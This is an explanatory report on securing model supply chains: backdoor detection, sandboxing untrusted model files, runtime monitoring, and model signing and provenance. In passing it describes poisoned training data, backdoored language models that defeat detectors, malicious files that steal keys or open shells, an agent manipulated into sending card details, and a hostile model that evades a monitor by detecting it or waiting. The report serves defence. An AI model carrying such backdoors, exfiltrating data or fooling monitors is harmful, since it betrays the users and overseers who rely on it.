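Google argued in 2023 that users need to know how a model was made because inspecting it is not enough, and backdoors support that view most strongly. Khilar reviews mathematical proofs that someone who constructs a network's weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient examiner could find, even with full access to the weights. The proofs cover particular kinds of network, such as image classifiers, and none that Khilar lists covers language models. In the experiments on language models, attackers who knew a detection method could usually defeat it, which also suggests that inspection is not enough.

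The common reply is that an honest company's model can be poisoned too. The company could describe its training fully and truthfully without knowing that a contractor had planted examples in the data, or that someone had put 250 documents on websites that the base model's developers later copied.

The reply is right, but it also makes inspection look more useful. An outsider who can only add documents to the training data can't reorder a model's units or penalize it during training for traces of the backdoor, because these require control of the weights or the training run. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that if a model can learn to recognize a trigger from poisoned data, an examiner with the weights can reconstruct that trigger. So inspection is most likely to work when the producer is honest. It is least likely to work against a dishonest producer, whose records are also worth little,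 so the group's main protection in that case is its choice of whom to deal with.

Knowing where a model came from also makes inspection more useful. If a scan finds a suspicious phrase in a model the company fine-tuned, the company can search its fine-tuning data for that phrase. A stranger who published a model on a hub might be unable or unwilling to search theirs.

A backdoor inherited from the base model would be the hardest to catch. Comparing the two models would not reveal it, because both would have it. Microsoft's scanner can examine the base model by itself, but Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it for backdoors that a model learns in supervised fine-tuning, not in its original training on web text. The company probably never saw that web text, so it could not search the text for a suspicious phrase.

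## Running an untrusted model in isolation

The university group may check every file and still be wrong about one. Scanners miss attacks, loaders have flaws, and a researcher who needs a particular audio model may find it only as a pickle file. Isolation limits the damage in these cases because a sandbox restricts what any program inside it can reach, whether or not anyone has recognized an attack.

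The *Security Policy* for llama.cpp, a widely used program for running GGUF models, tells users to "always execute untrusted models within a secure, isolated environment". Llama.cpp's developers, like PyTorch's, count models that draw on data from unknown sources as untrusted. Nearly every language model fits that description, since few recipients know what web text the base model learned from. The policy also says that trust is a matter of degree, so the right precautions depend on the model and its use.

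### What a sandbox must deny

A hostile model file usually needs something outside itself, such as a password to steal or a server to send it to. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, tested a monitoring tool on four demonstration attacks that Zhu and colleagues had built from ordinary TensorFlow functions. Each attack fails if the sandbox withholds the right things:

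| Attack | What the model does | What the sandbox should deny |
|---|---|---|
| LeakFile | Reads a private login key and sends it to the attacker's server | Credentials and outbound network access |
| LeakIP | Contacts the attacker's server, which reveals the victim's network address | Outbound network access |
| ExecuteCodeByInjection | Writes a Python file that takes the place of a popular library | Writable shared storage |
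| GetShell | Adds the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine, and sends out the username | Write access to users' folders, and outbound network access |

Cutting off the network is not enough, because ExecuteCodeByInjection needs no connection. If the sandbox shares a Python folder with the rest of the laboratory, the attack can alter a library there, and a colleague who later imports it will run the attacker's code outside the sandbox. On a shared server, the sandbox should contain only this project's files, so that a failure of the network block exposes as little data as possible.

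The group still has to make these choices when it uses sandboxing software. The developers of gVisor, a sandboxing tool from Google, warn that it does not limit what a service is allowed to access, and that users should be careful about what data they give a container. If a researcher attaches their home folder, even a well-isolated container can read every key in it.

Services that handle uploaded files need isolation too, as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face showed. The intrusion went through dataset processing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. Jeremy Powell, the security chief at Sumo Logic, told the magazine that the defenses that matter now are "the unglamorous ones", and named control of outbound traffic, separation between systems and careful handling of credentials.

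### The least access each stage needs

Handling a model involves up to four stages, and none of them needs every kind of access. For example, the files can be downloaded without being opened, then loaded without network access.

| Stage | Network | Can read | Can write | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading | The hub only | Nothing of the group's | One empty folder | A read-only token for this repository, if it is private |
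| Converting | None | The downloaded files | One output folder | None |
| Loading | None | The checked files and the installed libraries | A temporary folder | None |
| Running | A local channel for prompts and answers | The same as for loading | A temporary folder | None |

The company's safetensors files need no conversion unless the group wants to build its own GGUF file. After the download, the group should make the folder read-only and check the hashes from outside the sandbox, using software that nothing inside the sandbox could have altered.

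These limits should not interfere with a harmless model. Digregorio and colleagues observed that when PyTorch loaded harmless models, it read files from the Python installation and the model's folder, and wrote only to PyTorch's temporary locations. It opened no network connections and started no other programs. The libraries do more while they start up, and some try to connect to the internet, but those attempts simply fail in a sandbox without a network.

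A library normally loads and runs a model in the same process, so the group cannot easily remove permissions between the two stages. Both stages should run in the same sandbox, with access to a graphics processor if the model needs one. The llama.cpp developers advise against using the project's server programs on an untrusted network, so the model should accept prompts only from machines that the group controls.

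Mistakes in the sandbox settings are easy to make and hard to notice. Before loading the model, a researcher should try to open a web page, read a dummy key placed in their home folder, and write to the shared drive from inside the sandbox, and confirm that all three attempts fail.

### Containers, gVisor and Firecracker

A program can calculate by itself, but it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or send data over a network. It requests these operations through system calls. Sandboxes differ mainly in which software handles those calls.

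A program in an ordinary container, such as one made with Docker, makes system calls directly to the host machine's kernel. The kernel hides other programs and files from the container, limits its memory and processor time, and can refuse certain system calls. Refusing more calls makes the container safer but breaks programs that need them. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224 different system calls to run without problems.

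gVisor puts another program, the Sentry, between the container and the host. The Sentry has its own implementation of the system calls and never passes one straight through. It needs some help from the host kernel, but only through a short list of calls. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry cannot open files or create network connections on the host unless certain features are on. Restricting calls in this way should remove most of the risk, since Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code.

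Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services, starts a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Its developers assumed that the guest is untrusted, so the design allows for a hostile program taking over the guest kernel completely. The host needs only the Firecracker program and KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code in 2020, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, the usual alternative. Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* add a second barrier, a launcher called the jailer, which removes most of the Firecracker program's permissions.

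| Type | Shared with the host | What an escape requires | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The whole kernel, apart from any refused calls | One usable kernel flaw, or a careless setting | Almost none |
| gVisor | The kernel, through the Sentry's short list of calls | Usually a flaw in the Sentry and then a kernel flaw that the remaining calls can reach | Slower system calls, little effect on calculation |
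| Firecracker | KVM and the Firecracker program | A flaw in KVM, or a flaw in Firecracker and a way past the jailer | Under 125 milliseconds to start and under 5 MB of extra memory |

An old Linux flaw called Dirty Cow shows how a container can fail. A program exploited it by opening a particular system file and running several threads at once, timed to gain control of kernel memory. The program used only system calls that ordinary programs make.

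How much gVisor slows a program depends on how often the program makes system calls. Edera, which sells a competing product, cites a 2019 study in which these calls took 2 to 11 times as long under gVisor, though gVisor's developers have since introduced a faster method. If a job spends 1% of its time on system calls and each one takes 11 times as long, the whole job takes 10% longer. A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which requires no system calls, so the group would notice the delay mainly while reading 14 GB of weights from disk.

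Experts disagree about whether a virtual machine is safer than gVisor. Agache and colleagues argue that it is better to rely on a hardware boundary and a small amount of software than on a whole operating system. gVisor's developers reply that virtualization hardware alone does not make a system safe, because the software that supports a virtual machine can also have flaws. Each team is defending its own design, and neither cites a direct comparison of successful escapes.

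The difference between gVisor and a virtual machine matters less than the difference between either one and an ordinary container. The llama.cpp developers list containers among the acceptable sandboxes, but PyTorch's policy for TorchServe, its program for serving models, warns that loading an untrusted model archive in a container "does not guarantee isolation". The advice differs partly because a TorchServe archive contains Python code that the server runs. An ordinary container without a network is probably enough for the company's safetensors files. For a stranger's pickle or Python files, the group should use gVisor or a virtual machine.

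### Why graphics processors complicate isolation

Most groups run a 7-billion-parameter model on a graphics processor, or GPU. Programs control the GPU through a large driver that runs inside the kernel, and the GPU can read and write the computer's main memory directly. A sandbox with access to a GPU therefore has an extra route to the host.

A single option gives an ordinary container access to the host's GPUs, as Docker's *GPU access* explains. The program inside then uses the host's GPU driver, and a flaw in that driver could let an attacker take over the host.

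gVisor does not remove this danger. It checks each GPU request against a list of supported ones and then forwards it to the host's NVIDIA driver. The developers acknowledge in gVisor's *GPU Support* that gVisor is "much less effective" against flaws in the driver than against other kernel flaws, and that it adds no isolation in the hardware. By default it allows calculation but not graphics or video functions, which leaves an attacker less of the driver to attack. It also keeps nearly all its protection for the rest of the kernel.

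The developers urge users to install driver updates promptly. But each release of gVisor works only with specific driver versions, so the group may have to wait for a new gVisor release before it can install a security fix.

A virtual machine can isolate a model better by taking over the whole GPU, an arrangement known as passthrough. The host stops using the GPU and the virtual machine runs the driver, so a driver flaw compromises only the virtual machine. A hardware unit called the IOMMU then confines the GPU to the virtual machine's memory. The Firecracker contributor ShadowCurse (2026) warns that without the IOMMU, the GPU could read or change any memory on the host.

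Passthrough has several practical costs:

- **A spare GPU.** Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes an experimental version that requires a GPU nothing else is using. A workstation whose only GPU also drives the screen does not qualify.
- **Linked devices.** The IOMMU cannot always separate one device from its neighbors. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page therefore treats each inseparable group as the smallest unit that a host can hand over securely.
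- **More memory.** The host has to reserve all the virtual machine's memory at the start, according to Firecracker's plans for the feature, which takes away some of the advantage of a lightweight design.
- **Leftover data.** Someone has to clear the GPU before another virtual machine uses it.

Firecracker's original developers left out GPU support to keep the program small. ShadowCurse's proposal to add GPU passthrough was still open in June 2026, so a group that wants to use a GPU inside a virtual machine may need a different tool.

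The group could also start by running the model on a CPU. Answers would be slow, but the group could load the files and try some prompts without exposing the GPU driver. The GPU is a smaller concern if the weights are in safetensors and the loading code comes from a trusted library. That library controls which requests go to the driver, so an attacker would first need a way to run their own code.

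Sharing a GPU creates a different risk. The llama.cpp developers note that researchers have used side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing, to extract data from other programs on the same GPU. gVisor gives little protection against hardware side channels, so the group should not run an untrusted model on a GPU while someone else's confidential job is using it.

### Detecting abnormal behavior at each stage

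A sandbox can stop a hostile model's attack without anyone noticing the attack. Digregorio and colleagues built a tool called RE-MOAT to detect such attacks. They reasoned that PyTorch models, unlike ordinary programs, all do almost the same things, because the same library loads and runs them. A short list of normal actions can therefore serve for thousands of models.

RE-MOAT works as follows:

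1. It loads the libraries and completes their setup before it starts watching, so that it does not mistake a library's behavior for the model's.
2. It marks the start and end of one stage, such as loading the file or producing an answer, and intercepts every system call in between.
3. It translates each call into an action with its context. Reading the model file and reading the system's password file are different actions, even though both use the same call.
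4. It compares the action with a list of what is normal for that library at that stage. It records anything else as a violation.

To make the lists, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They checked every new action by hand before allowing it. The lists have only 4 to 21 entries each. For example, a Keras model is allowed to start one other program while loading, `uname`, which reports the type of operating system. The lists cover loading and inference (producing answers) for PyTorch and Keras, and inference for TensorFlow. None covers training.

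| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 31 demonstration attacks, including four that used a flaw not yet public | Detected all 31 |
| 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face | Flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious |
| 334 pickle models from the PickleBall study | No errors under the researchers' own labels, but 21 of 80 malicious files missed under the earlier labels |

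The Hugging Face test had no false alarms across a large number of files, which suggests a true false-alarm rate below about one in 26,000. Hugging Face's own scanner labels do much worse, as the sample of 21 "unsafe" files showed.

Nobody inspected the files that RE-MOAT did not flag, so the number of attacks it missed in that test is unknown. The researchers also examined only loading, so they would have missed an attack that begins with the first prompt. They excluded files larger than 16 GiB and another 10,815 that needed extra libraries.

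The 21 disputed files matter less than the 26% miss rate suggests. Digregorio and colleagues relabeled them as benign because 18 only made the loader print a message or do something similar, and the other three could not do harm as written. That is fair for a tool that looks for damage to the machine, but most recipients would still want to refuse a model file that runs its author's code, and PickleBall blocked all 21.

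On a laptop without a GPU, setup took between 0.13 and 2.3 seconds, and monitoring added as much as 3.2 seconds. The delay during loading grows with the size of the file, so it may be longer for 14 GB of weights. The researchers did not measure models running on a GPU. Such models make many additional requests to the driver, and the lists would probably need new entries for those requests.

RE-MOAT records violations but does not block them. If a model sends a key to an attacker, the group learns of it only afterwards, so the model has to be monitored in a sandbox that contains no real keys. A hostile model could also avoid detection by checking for a monitor or waiting until the test is over. Digregorio and colleagues built no defense against this, but they know of no model that has tried it. A clean run is therefore good evidence of how the model behaved during the test, but weaker evidence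 of how it will behave later.

### What isolation leaves unsolved

A model can give false answers without breaking any of the sandbox's rules. When a poisoned chat template makes a model name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the software makes the same kinds of system calls as it would if the model correctly named Canberra. RE-MOAT would not detect this attack, and its developers deliberately excluded attacks on a model's answers. If the company's model writes a login page with a security hole, the hole becomes dangerous only when a programmer moves the code to a real server, outside the sandbox.

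People also copy commands from an isolated model's answers and run them on other computers. The command in the Mir2k models' replies extracted malware from the model file, so it would have failed on a computer without a copy of that file, but a command that downloads a program would work on any computer with an internet connection. The group should run commands from a model's answers only after someone understands what they do.

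Displaying a model's answer can leak data even when the model's own network access is blocked. If the group's chat page automatically loads any image that an answer links to, a hostile model could put part of a confidential conversation into the image's web address, and the reader's browser would send it to the attacker. The chat page should therefore show links as plain text.

Tools create a larger gap in the isolation because the group has to open the sandbox to make them work. For example, a model that could otherwise only write text can send email once it is connected to a mailbox. In Fogel and colleagues' shopping test, the agent needed internet access for its job, and it used that access to send card details to the attacker. A rule that allowed connections only to the shop would have blocked that transfer, but it would not have stopped the agent from ordering the wrong goods.

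A group running an untrusted model in a sandbox should review the sandbox again whenever it connects a tool to the model. It can give the tool a separate account that can reach only the files and network addresses it needs, and require a person to approve payments, deletions and outgoing messages. For an AI research assistant that only needs to search papers, a read-only copy of the library is safer than a login to the university network.

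## Signing a model and checking who signed it

A sandbox limits what a hostile file can do, but it cannot show who produced the file. The university group has agreed to accept a model from one producer and needs to confirm that the 14 GB on its disk are what that producer sent. A signed manifest lets it do so. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a common format for such manifests. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) write in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the format works for models of any file type and size.

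### From four files to one signature

The company's real delivery has fourteen files, but four are enough to show the procedure: `config.json`, `tokenizer.json`, `chat_template.jinja` and `model.safetensors`. The company runs a free tool called `model_signing` on the folder. The tool comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, and works as follows:

1. It hashes each file. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the manual page for this step, gives SHA-256 as the default method.
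2. It builds the manifest, which here has four entries.
3. It puts the manifest in canonical form, which means writing it according to fixed rules. The same four entries in a different order would mean the same thing but consist of different bytes, so a signature for one version would not fit the other.
4. It signs the result with a private key.
5. It writes the manifest, the signature and the material for checking them to a small separate file, `model.sig`. The model's own files stay as they were.

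The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group that includes Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft. Its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains that the signature is kept in a separate file because storing it inside the model would mean adapting every model format, and new formats keep appearing.

One signature covers the whole set because, if each file were signed separately, an intruder could put last year's chat template, with its genuine signature, next to this year's weights, and every file would pass. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) makes this point. It also argues against treating the model as one big block, saying that a recipient would have to load all of it into memory to check it. That argument is weak, since a program can hash a file piece by piece, and Sigstore's tool reads 1 MB at a time by default.

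The better reason for hashing files separately is speed. If one processor core hashes 500 MB per second, it would take about 28 seconds to hash the company's 14 GB. With a core for each of the four weight files, hashing would take about 9 seconds, the time needed for the largest file (4.6 GB). The tool can also split files into 1 GB pieces, cutting the time to about 2 seconds if there were enough cores and the disk could keep up. These delays are too short to justify skipping the check for a model of this size.

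### What verification reports

Suppose an intruder at the hub changes the chat template after the company has signed the model, and adds a Python file called `helper.py`. The group downloads everything and runs the tool. It checks that the signature fits the manifest and that the expected signer made it. Then it hashes the files in the folder and compares the new list with the signed one. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened:

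| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash that the group computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | `91c4…` | `91c4…` | Match |
| `tokenizer.json` | `e07a…` | `e07a…` | Match |
| `model.safetensors` | `3d5f…` | `3d5f…` | Match |
| `chat_template.jinja` | `b826…` | `47f0…` | Altered |
| `helper.py` | None | `c19e…` | Added |

The signature on the manifest is still valid because the intruder did not touch it, but verification fails. By default, either change alone would cause this, because the two lists must match. Sigstore's *model_signing*, the main manual page, treats any mismatch as a sign that someone has compromised the model. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its Granite models, tells users to make sure that no files have been "added, removed, or modified" before they run the check.

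The tool's error message may not identify the file that caused verification to fail. In Red Hat's April 2025 demonstration, someone deletes `config.json` from a signed model, and an early version of the tool prints "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch", even though the signature is fine and the problem is the missing file. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* adds that the command returns a nonzero exit status, which an automated script can use to stop before loading the model.

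A check can fail for reasons other than an attack. IBM reminds users to fetch the tensor files first, since a copy of a repository may contain short pointers in place of the weights. An interrupted download would also fail the check. The group should download the files again and, if they still fail, leave them unopened and contact the company.

The tool does not check every added file. It ignores files that belong to the version-control system git, including everything in the `.github` folder, so an intruder could put a program there without causing a failure. The program could not start by itself, and verification would fail if someone had altered `config.json` to call it. Users can also exempt other paths with `--ignore-paths`. An exemption for `helper.py`, or any setting that skips files missing from the manifest, would let the intruder's file pass. It is safest to copy only the files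 listed in the manifest into the folder the group loads the model from. Red Hat shows how to decode `model.sig` and read that list.

The group also has to trust the tool, since a fake version could approve any model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* therefore advises users to check the hash of the `model-signing` package when they install it.

### Why the group must know the signer in advance

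A more careful intruder would make a new manifest from the altered folder, sign it with their own key and replace `model.sig`. The signature would then be valid and all five hashes would match, but the key would belong to the wrong signer.

The group can catch this only if it tells the tool which signer to expect. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to the October 2025 version, a user checking a Sigstore signature supplies the signer's identity, such as an email address, and the service that confirmed it, such as Google's login. For a signature made with a bare key, the user supplies the company's public key instead. The manual says there are "no sensible defaults" for verification, because the tool cannot know whom the user trusts.

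The expected identity has to come from a source the intruder does not control, such as the collaboration agreement or a call to a phone number the group already had. If a researcher copies it from the repository's README or from `model.sig` itself, the check shows only that the signer matches the name supplied with the files.

The signer and the verifier should both record the exact identity and the login service that confirmed it. IBM's page gives the Granite address once as granite.preview@ibm.com and once with capital letters, a small inconsistency but an awkward one in a security check. The login service matters because a careless one might issue a login for an address that the user does not own.

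The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking the signer's identity before checking the files. This order also avoids hashing 14 GB of files signed by someone unknown.

### Bare keys, certificates and Sigstore

The format allows several kinds of key, which differ mainly in how the recipient learns whose key it is.

| Method | What the recipient needs beforehand | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
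| Bare key | The producer's public key | A thief can sign until the recipient hears of the theft | Partners who exchange models occasionally |
| Organization's certificate | The organization's root certificate | The organization has to protect long-lived keys | Organizations that already issue certificates |
| Public Sigstore | The signer's identity and login service | Anyone who takes over the login can sign, and the record is public | Public releases |
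| Private Sigstore | The settings for the organization's own service | Someone has to run that service | Frequent confidential deliveries |

A bare key is the simplest option. The company generates a pair of keys with two commands and gives the group the public one. Nothing in the key shows who owns it, so the group should confirm it over a second channel, for example by having the two sides read out the key's hash on a video call. Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* also documents signing with a key on a hardware device. Malware on an employee's laptop could not easily copy such a key, though it might still use the device while it was plugged in.

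A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a named holder. If the company has a certificate authority, an office that issues such statements, the group needs only the authority's root certificate, so the company can replace a signing key without asking the group to install the new key. A company can also sign its own certificate, but nobody else vouches for the name in it, and Red Hat warns that many organizations' security policies discourage this.

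Sigstore avoids long-lived signing keys. To sign a model, an employee logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a signing key to the employee's identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, this certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in Rekor, a public log from which nobody can remove entries.

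Recipients can still verify the model years later because `model.sig` includes the expired certificate, a timestamp and proof that the signature is in the log. Together these show that the employee signed while the certificate was valid.

An automated system can sign in the same way. On GitHub, for instance, the identity in the certificate consists of the repository, the workflow file and the branch the job ran from. The group would then know that the company's release process signed the model, not just that someone with a company email address did. But anyone who can change the workflow can use it to get a signature, so the company has to restrict who can edit it.

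Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default because the average developer would not want to manage keys and replace them after a theft, which is a good argument for public releases. But Google goes too far in claiming that the log rules out split-view attacks, in which different users get different models, so that "any user would get the exact same model". A dishonest producer could sign two versions and send them to different users, and both would pass verification. The log would contain both entries, but someone would have to look for them and ask why there were two.

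The same limit applies to a stolen login. A thief who signs as the company leaves a record in the log, which Sigstore advises signers to watch for signatures they did not make. Sigstore was still developing its own monitoring tool in October 2025. If the company does not watch the log, the record will help investigators afterwards but will not stop the group from accepting the thief's model.

A certificate or a bare key is the better choice for the company and the university group. They already have a safe way to exchange a key, so they gain little from a service designed for people who don't know each other. The service is more useful for a public release, because the producer cannot call every downloader, and many downloaders will recognize an address at the producer's domain but not a string of random characters.

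### What a public log reveals about a private collaboration

Signing a model with the public version of Sigstore publishes the signer's identity and the time of signing in a public log, but not the weights. If a company signs under an employee's email address, that address stays in the log permanently. A competitor who watches the log could learn when the company finishes its models and how often it releases new ones. Using a role address, as IBM does, hides the employee's name, but the competitor can still see when each model was signed.

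The log could also help someone confirm a leak. An outsider who obtained a copy of the company's four files could rebuild the manifest from them using the format's fixed rules, then test it against the signatures logged under the company's identity. A match would show that the leaked model is genuine. The company may not care, but it should decide whether it does before signing, because it cannot withdraw the entry later.

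An organization that wants short-lived certificates without a public record can run its own Sigstore service. Red Hat's *rh model signing*, a preview version of the tool, describes the setup. The recipient downloads and registers a small file of trusted keys once, and the software then handles key changes automatically. If an intruder supplies that first file, the recipient will trust the intruder's service from then on, so the company should confirm the file's hash over another channel. This setup is too much work for a single delivery to one university group.

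### Imitated and reused names

People usually identify a model by its name on a hub, but a name is poor evidence of who made the model. In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter and spread malware through the instructions in its README. The hub showed about 244,000 downloads. Many of these were probably artificial, but visitors had no way to know this and would have taken the number as a sign that the model was genuine.

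A signature would have protected only people who knew what OpenAI's signature should look like and required it. The impostor could have signed the repository with their own account, and every hash would have matched. A badge that reads only "signed" could therefore make such a repository look more trustworthy. Hubs should show the signer's identity beside the badge, and recipients should compare it with one they already know.

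A model name is harder to distrust if it once belonged to a real producer. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described how attackers could re-register abandoned model names on Hugging Face. A model's full name there begins with its owner's account name. If the owner deletes the account, someone else can register the same account name and upload a different model under the old full name. Any program that still downloads the model by name then gets the new owner's files, without anyone mistyping the name or mistaking a lookalike for it.

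Checking a signature stops this attack if the expected identity is independent of the hub, because the new owner gets the name but not the old owner's private key. Pinning a commit should also help, since the new repository would not contain the old commit.

But identities based on logins could have the same weakness. If a company closes and its domain lapses, whoever buys the domain can receive email at the old addresses and perhaps log in with them. A hub that signs models under account names would have a similar problem if it let new users take old names. The group should stop accepting an identity when the company says that the address or project has closed.

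### When to sign and when to check

The company should sign the model as soon as training ends. If it waits until publication, a malicious employee or an intruder on its storage server can change the weights first, and the company will sign the altered version. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing both when training ends and at publication, so that the company can compare the two signatures and see whether anything changed in storage.

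If the company converts the weights or corrects the chat template between those points, it has to sign the new files. It should keep the earlier signature as a record of the version it started from.

The group should verify the files right after downloading them and again just before loading them. The second check matters if the files spend weeks on a shared drive, where a colleague or malware could alter them. Hashing takes only about half a minute. The second check is less necessary if the group copies the files to a read-only folder after the first, as it should for the sandbox.

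Hubs can also check signatures at upload, which helps them catch damaged or suspicious files early. But the Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that this adds little for recipients, who should check the signatures themselves.

### Adoption at NVIDIA, Kaggle and Hugging Face

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. It says that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalog, and that this made NGC the first major hub to offer signatures. In its manual, NVIDIA claims more broadly that it signs all models in the catalog. The narrower claim is safer to rely on, because NVIDIA's command for listing models has a column that shows whether each one has a signed version.

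NVIDIA uses certificates instead of Sigstore logins. Users download its public certificate from an NVIDIA server and give it to the tool. Because NVIDIA supplies the models, the signatures and the certificate, an intruder who controlled the services that deliver them could replace all three. A careful user would save the certificate after the first download and investigate if it changed without an announcement.

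NVIDIA also signs models that other companies made. Its announcement shows the "Signed" badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature lets a user confirm that NVIDIA published those files, but not that they are identical to the files Meta released. The user would need a signature or a list of hashes from Meta to check that.

Kaggle, Google's hub, has instead tried signing models automatically. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), when a producer uploads a model, the hub signs it under the uploader's account, using Sigstore. This takes no extra effort from the producer, which probably matters more for adoption than any technical detail. It is less clear how far Kaggle has got, because OpenSSF writes that it "integrated" the format into Kaggle but also calls the work an experiment and describes the features of a prototype.

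Automatic signing by a model hub protects less than signing by the company that produced the model. The Coalition for Secure AI claims that signatures eliminate the risk of a malicious or hacked hub altering a model. This holds if the company signs with a key that the hub cannot access. If the hub signs for the company, an intruder who controls the hub's signing system can alter the model and then sign it in the company's name. Automatic signing still helps detect later changes and changes to copies stored elsewhere.

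Hugging Face is the most important hub because of its size, but it seems to be behind on signing. Researchers who compared software registries in 2024 found signing far rarer there than in registries that require it. In April 2025 Red Hat still listed integration with Hugging Face as a hope for the future, and in July 2025 OpenSSF named only NGC and Kaggle as hubs that had adopted the format. Producers can still sign models they share on Hugging Face, because the signature is an ordinary file. They can upload `model.sig` to their repository, and users can verify it without any help from Hugging Face.

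IBM distributes its Granite signatures as ordinary files in this way. However, IBM calls model signing experimental and warns that later versions may break compatibility. Google described version 1.0 of the tool as stable in April 2025, but the package listing for version 1.1.1 still classified it as "Alpha" six months later. The company and the group should therefore agree on a version and keep a copy of it, so they can still check old signatures after an update.

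### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or login approved a particular set of files. If someone poisoned the training data, the company would sign the backdoored weights in good faith, and the group's check would succeed. The same would happen if an intruder changed the chat template before the signing. The person behind the Mir2k account could also have signed those GGUF files, which contained hidden malware.

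It doesn't show that the files are safe to open either. The tool hashes a pickle the same way it hashes a safetensors file, so the group still needs its rule against pickles.

A signature also doesn't show that a model is current. Suppose the company finds a flaw in its model and sends a corrected version with a new signature. The old files still match their old signature, so an intruder at the hub could put both back, and the group would see a valid signature from the right company on the flawed model. To prevent this, the company should tell the group the hash of each new manifest directly. Red Hat's preview tool has a `digest` command that reduces a whole model to one hash for such purposes.

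Signatures do little against theft. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that they help producers assert ownership and detect unauthorized copies, but a thief can delete `model.sig`, sign the weights under another name and publish them. The producer could still use its earlier signature as evidence that it had the model first, which might help in a lawsuit. The group should not accept the coalition's claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because signing a harmful model makes it easier to prove where the model came from.

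That accountability is probably the most useful thing a signature adds beyond protection against tampering. If the group finds a backdoor, the company cannot plausibly blame the hub, and both sides can be sure they are examining the same files. The Coalition for Secure AI wants producers to sign other claims too, such as which data they used or how the model scored on a test.

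## Recording how a model was made

A valid signature on the manifest shows the university group which files the company approved, but not how the company made them. The company can sign further statements to cover that. A signed statement about an artifact is called an attestation, and the Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds:

| Kind of claim | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this hash, as attested by A | The company signs its manifest |
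| Provenance | Process P produced model X from inputs I, as attested by A | The company signs a record of its fine-tuning run |
| Other properties | Model X has property P, as attested by A | A test laboratory signs the model's score on a coding test |

Every claim identifies the person or organization making it. The recipient decides whether to trust that identity, then checks the signature before relying on the claim. If the claim proves false, the recipient trusts the signer less. The coalition calls this the claimant model. Outsiders can add their own attestations, so the group need not rely on the company for everything.

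### A provenance statement for the company's model

A common format for attestations is the in-toto statement. It starts with the artifacts that the claim covers and their hashes, as *Sentry* (2025) explains, and goes inside a signed envelope. OpenSSF's signature format already stores a model's manifest as an in-toto statement, so the company could use the same kind of file for its training record. Simplified, with invented names and shortened hashes, the record might read:

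```
Output:         support-model-7b, manifest hash 5a1e…
Process:        supervised fine-tuning, 3 passes over the data
Base model:     open-base-7b, manifest hash c3f7…
Dataset:        support-chats version 4, 60,000 examples, hash 19bb…
Training code:  finetune repository, commit e604…
Software:       container image, hash 77d1…
Build system:   company training cluster, account "trainer"
Signed by:      the cluster's record-keeping service
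```

The hashes matter more than the names. If someone changed the contents of "support-chats" next month and kept the name, the hash would no longer match. The output hash ties the record to the files on the group's disk, so nobody can attach the record to a different model.

The dataset probably needs its own record. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend that producers who clean or filter data before training save the result as a new dataset, with a separate provenance document that links to the original. If a contractor slipped poisoned examples into the company's data, these documents would help investigators find the step where the examples first appeared.

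### Three levels of maturity

The Coalition for Secure AI expects organizations to adopt attestations in three stages:

| Level | What the producer signs | What it adds for the university group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model's files, treated as a sealed package | Proof of who approved the files and that nobody has changed them |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links from the model to the models and other artifacts it depends on | A trail from the company's model back to its base model |
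| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy | Detailed, machine-readable claims about training and testing | Automatic rules, such as refusing models trained on unapproved data |

The signed manifest puts the company at level 1. The record above would take it most of the way to level 3, but the tools were not ready when the coalition published its paper in September 2025. OpenSSF's signing project was still hoping to add signed provenance.

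A chain also depends on people outside the company. If the developers of the base model never signed it, the company can record the hash of the copy it downloaded but cannot prove where that copy came from. The coalition accepts that partners will be at different levels and advises organizations to plan for incomplete chains.

### SLSA and the training run

A dishonest employee could write and sign a false provenance statement. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a software producer guards against this. Google published it in 2021, basing it on internal rules that stop any employee from changing production software alone, and later gave it to OpenSSF.

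The company could produce its training record in several ways. An employee could write it after the run, but might make mistakes or lie. The training script could write it automatically, which would prevent accidental errors, but the employee who runs the script could still edit it. A separate service could observe the run and sign the record with a key that the employee cannot use. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that a high SLSA level requires this last arrangement, in which the person who starts the build does not control the environment that generates the record. A high level makes the record more believable without improving the model itself.

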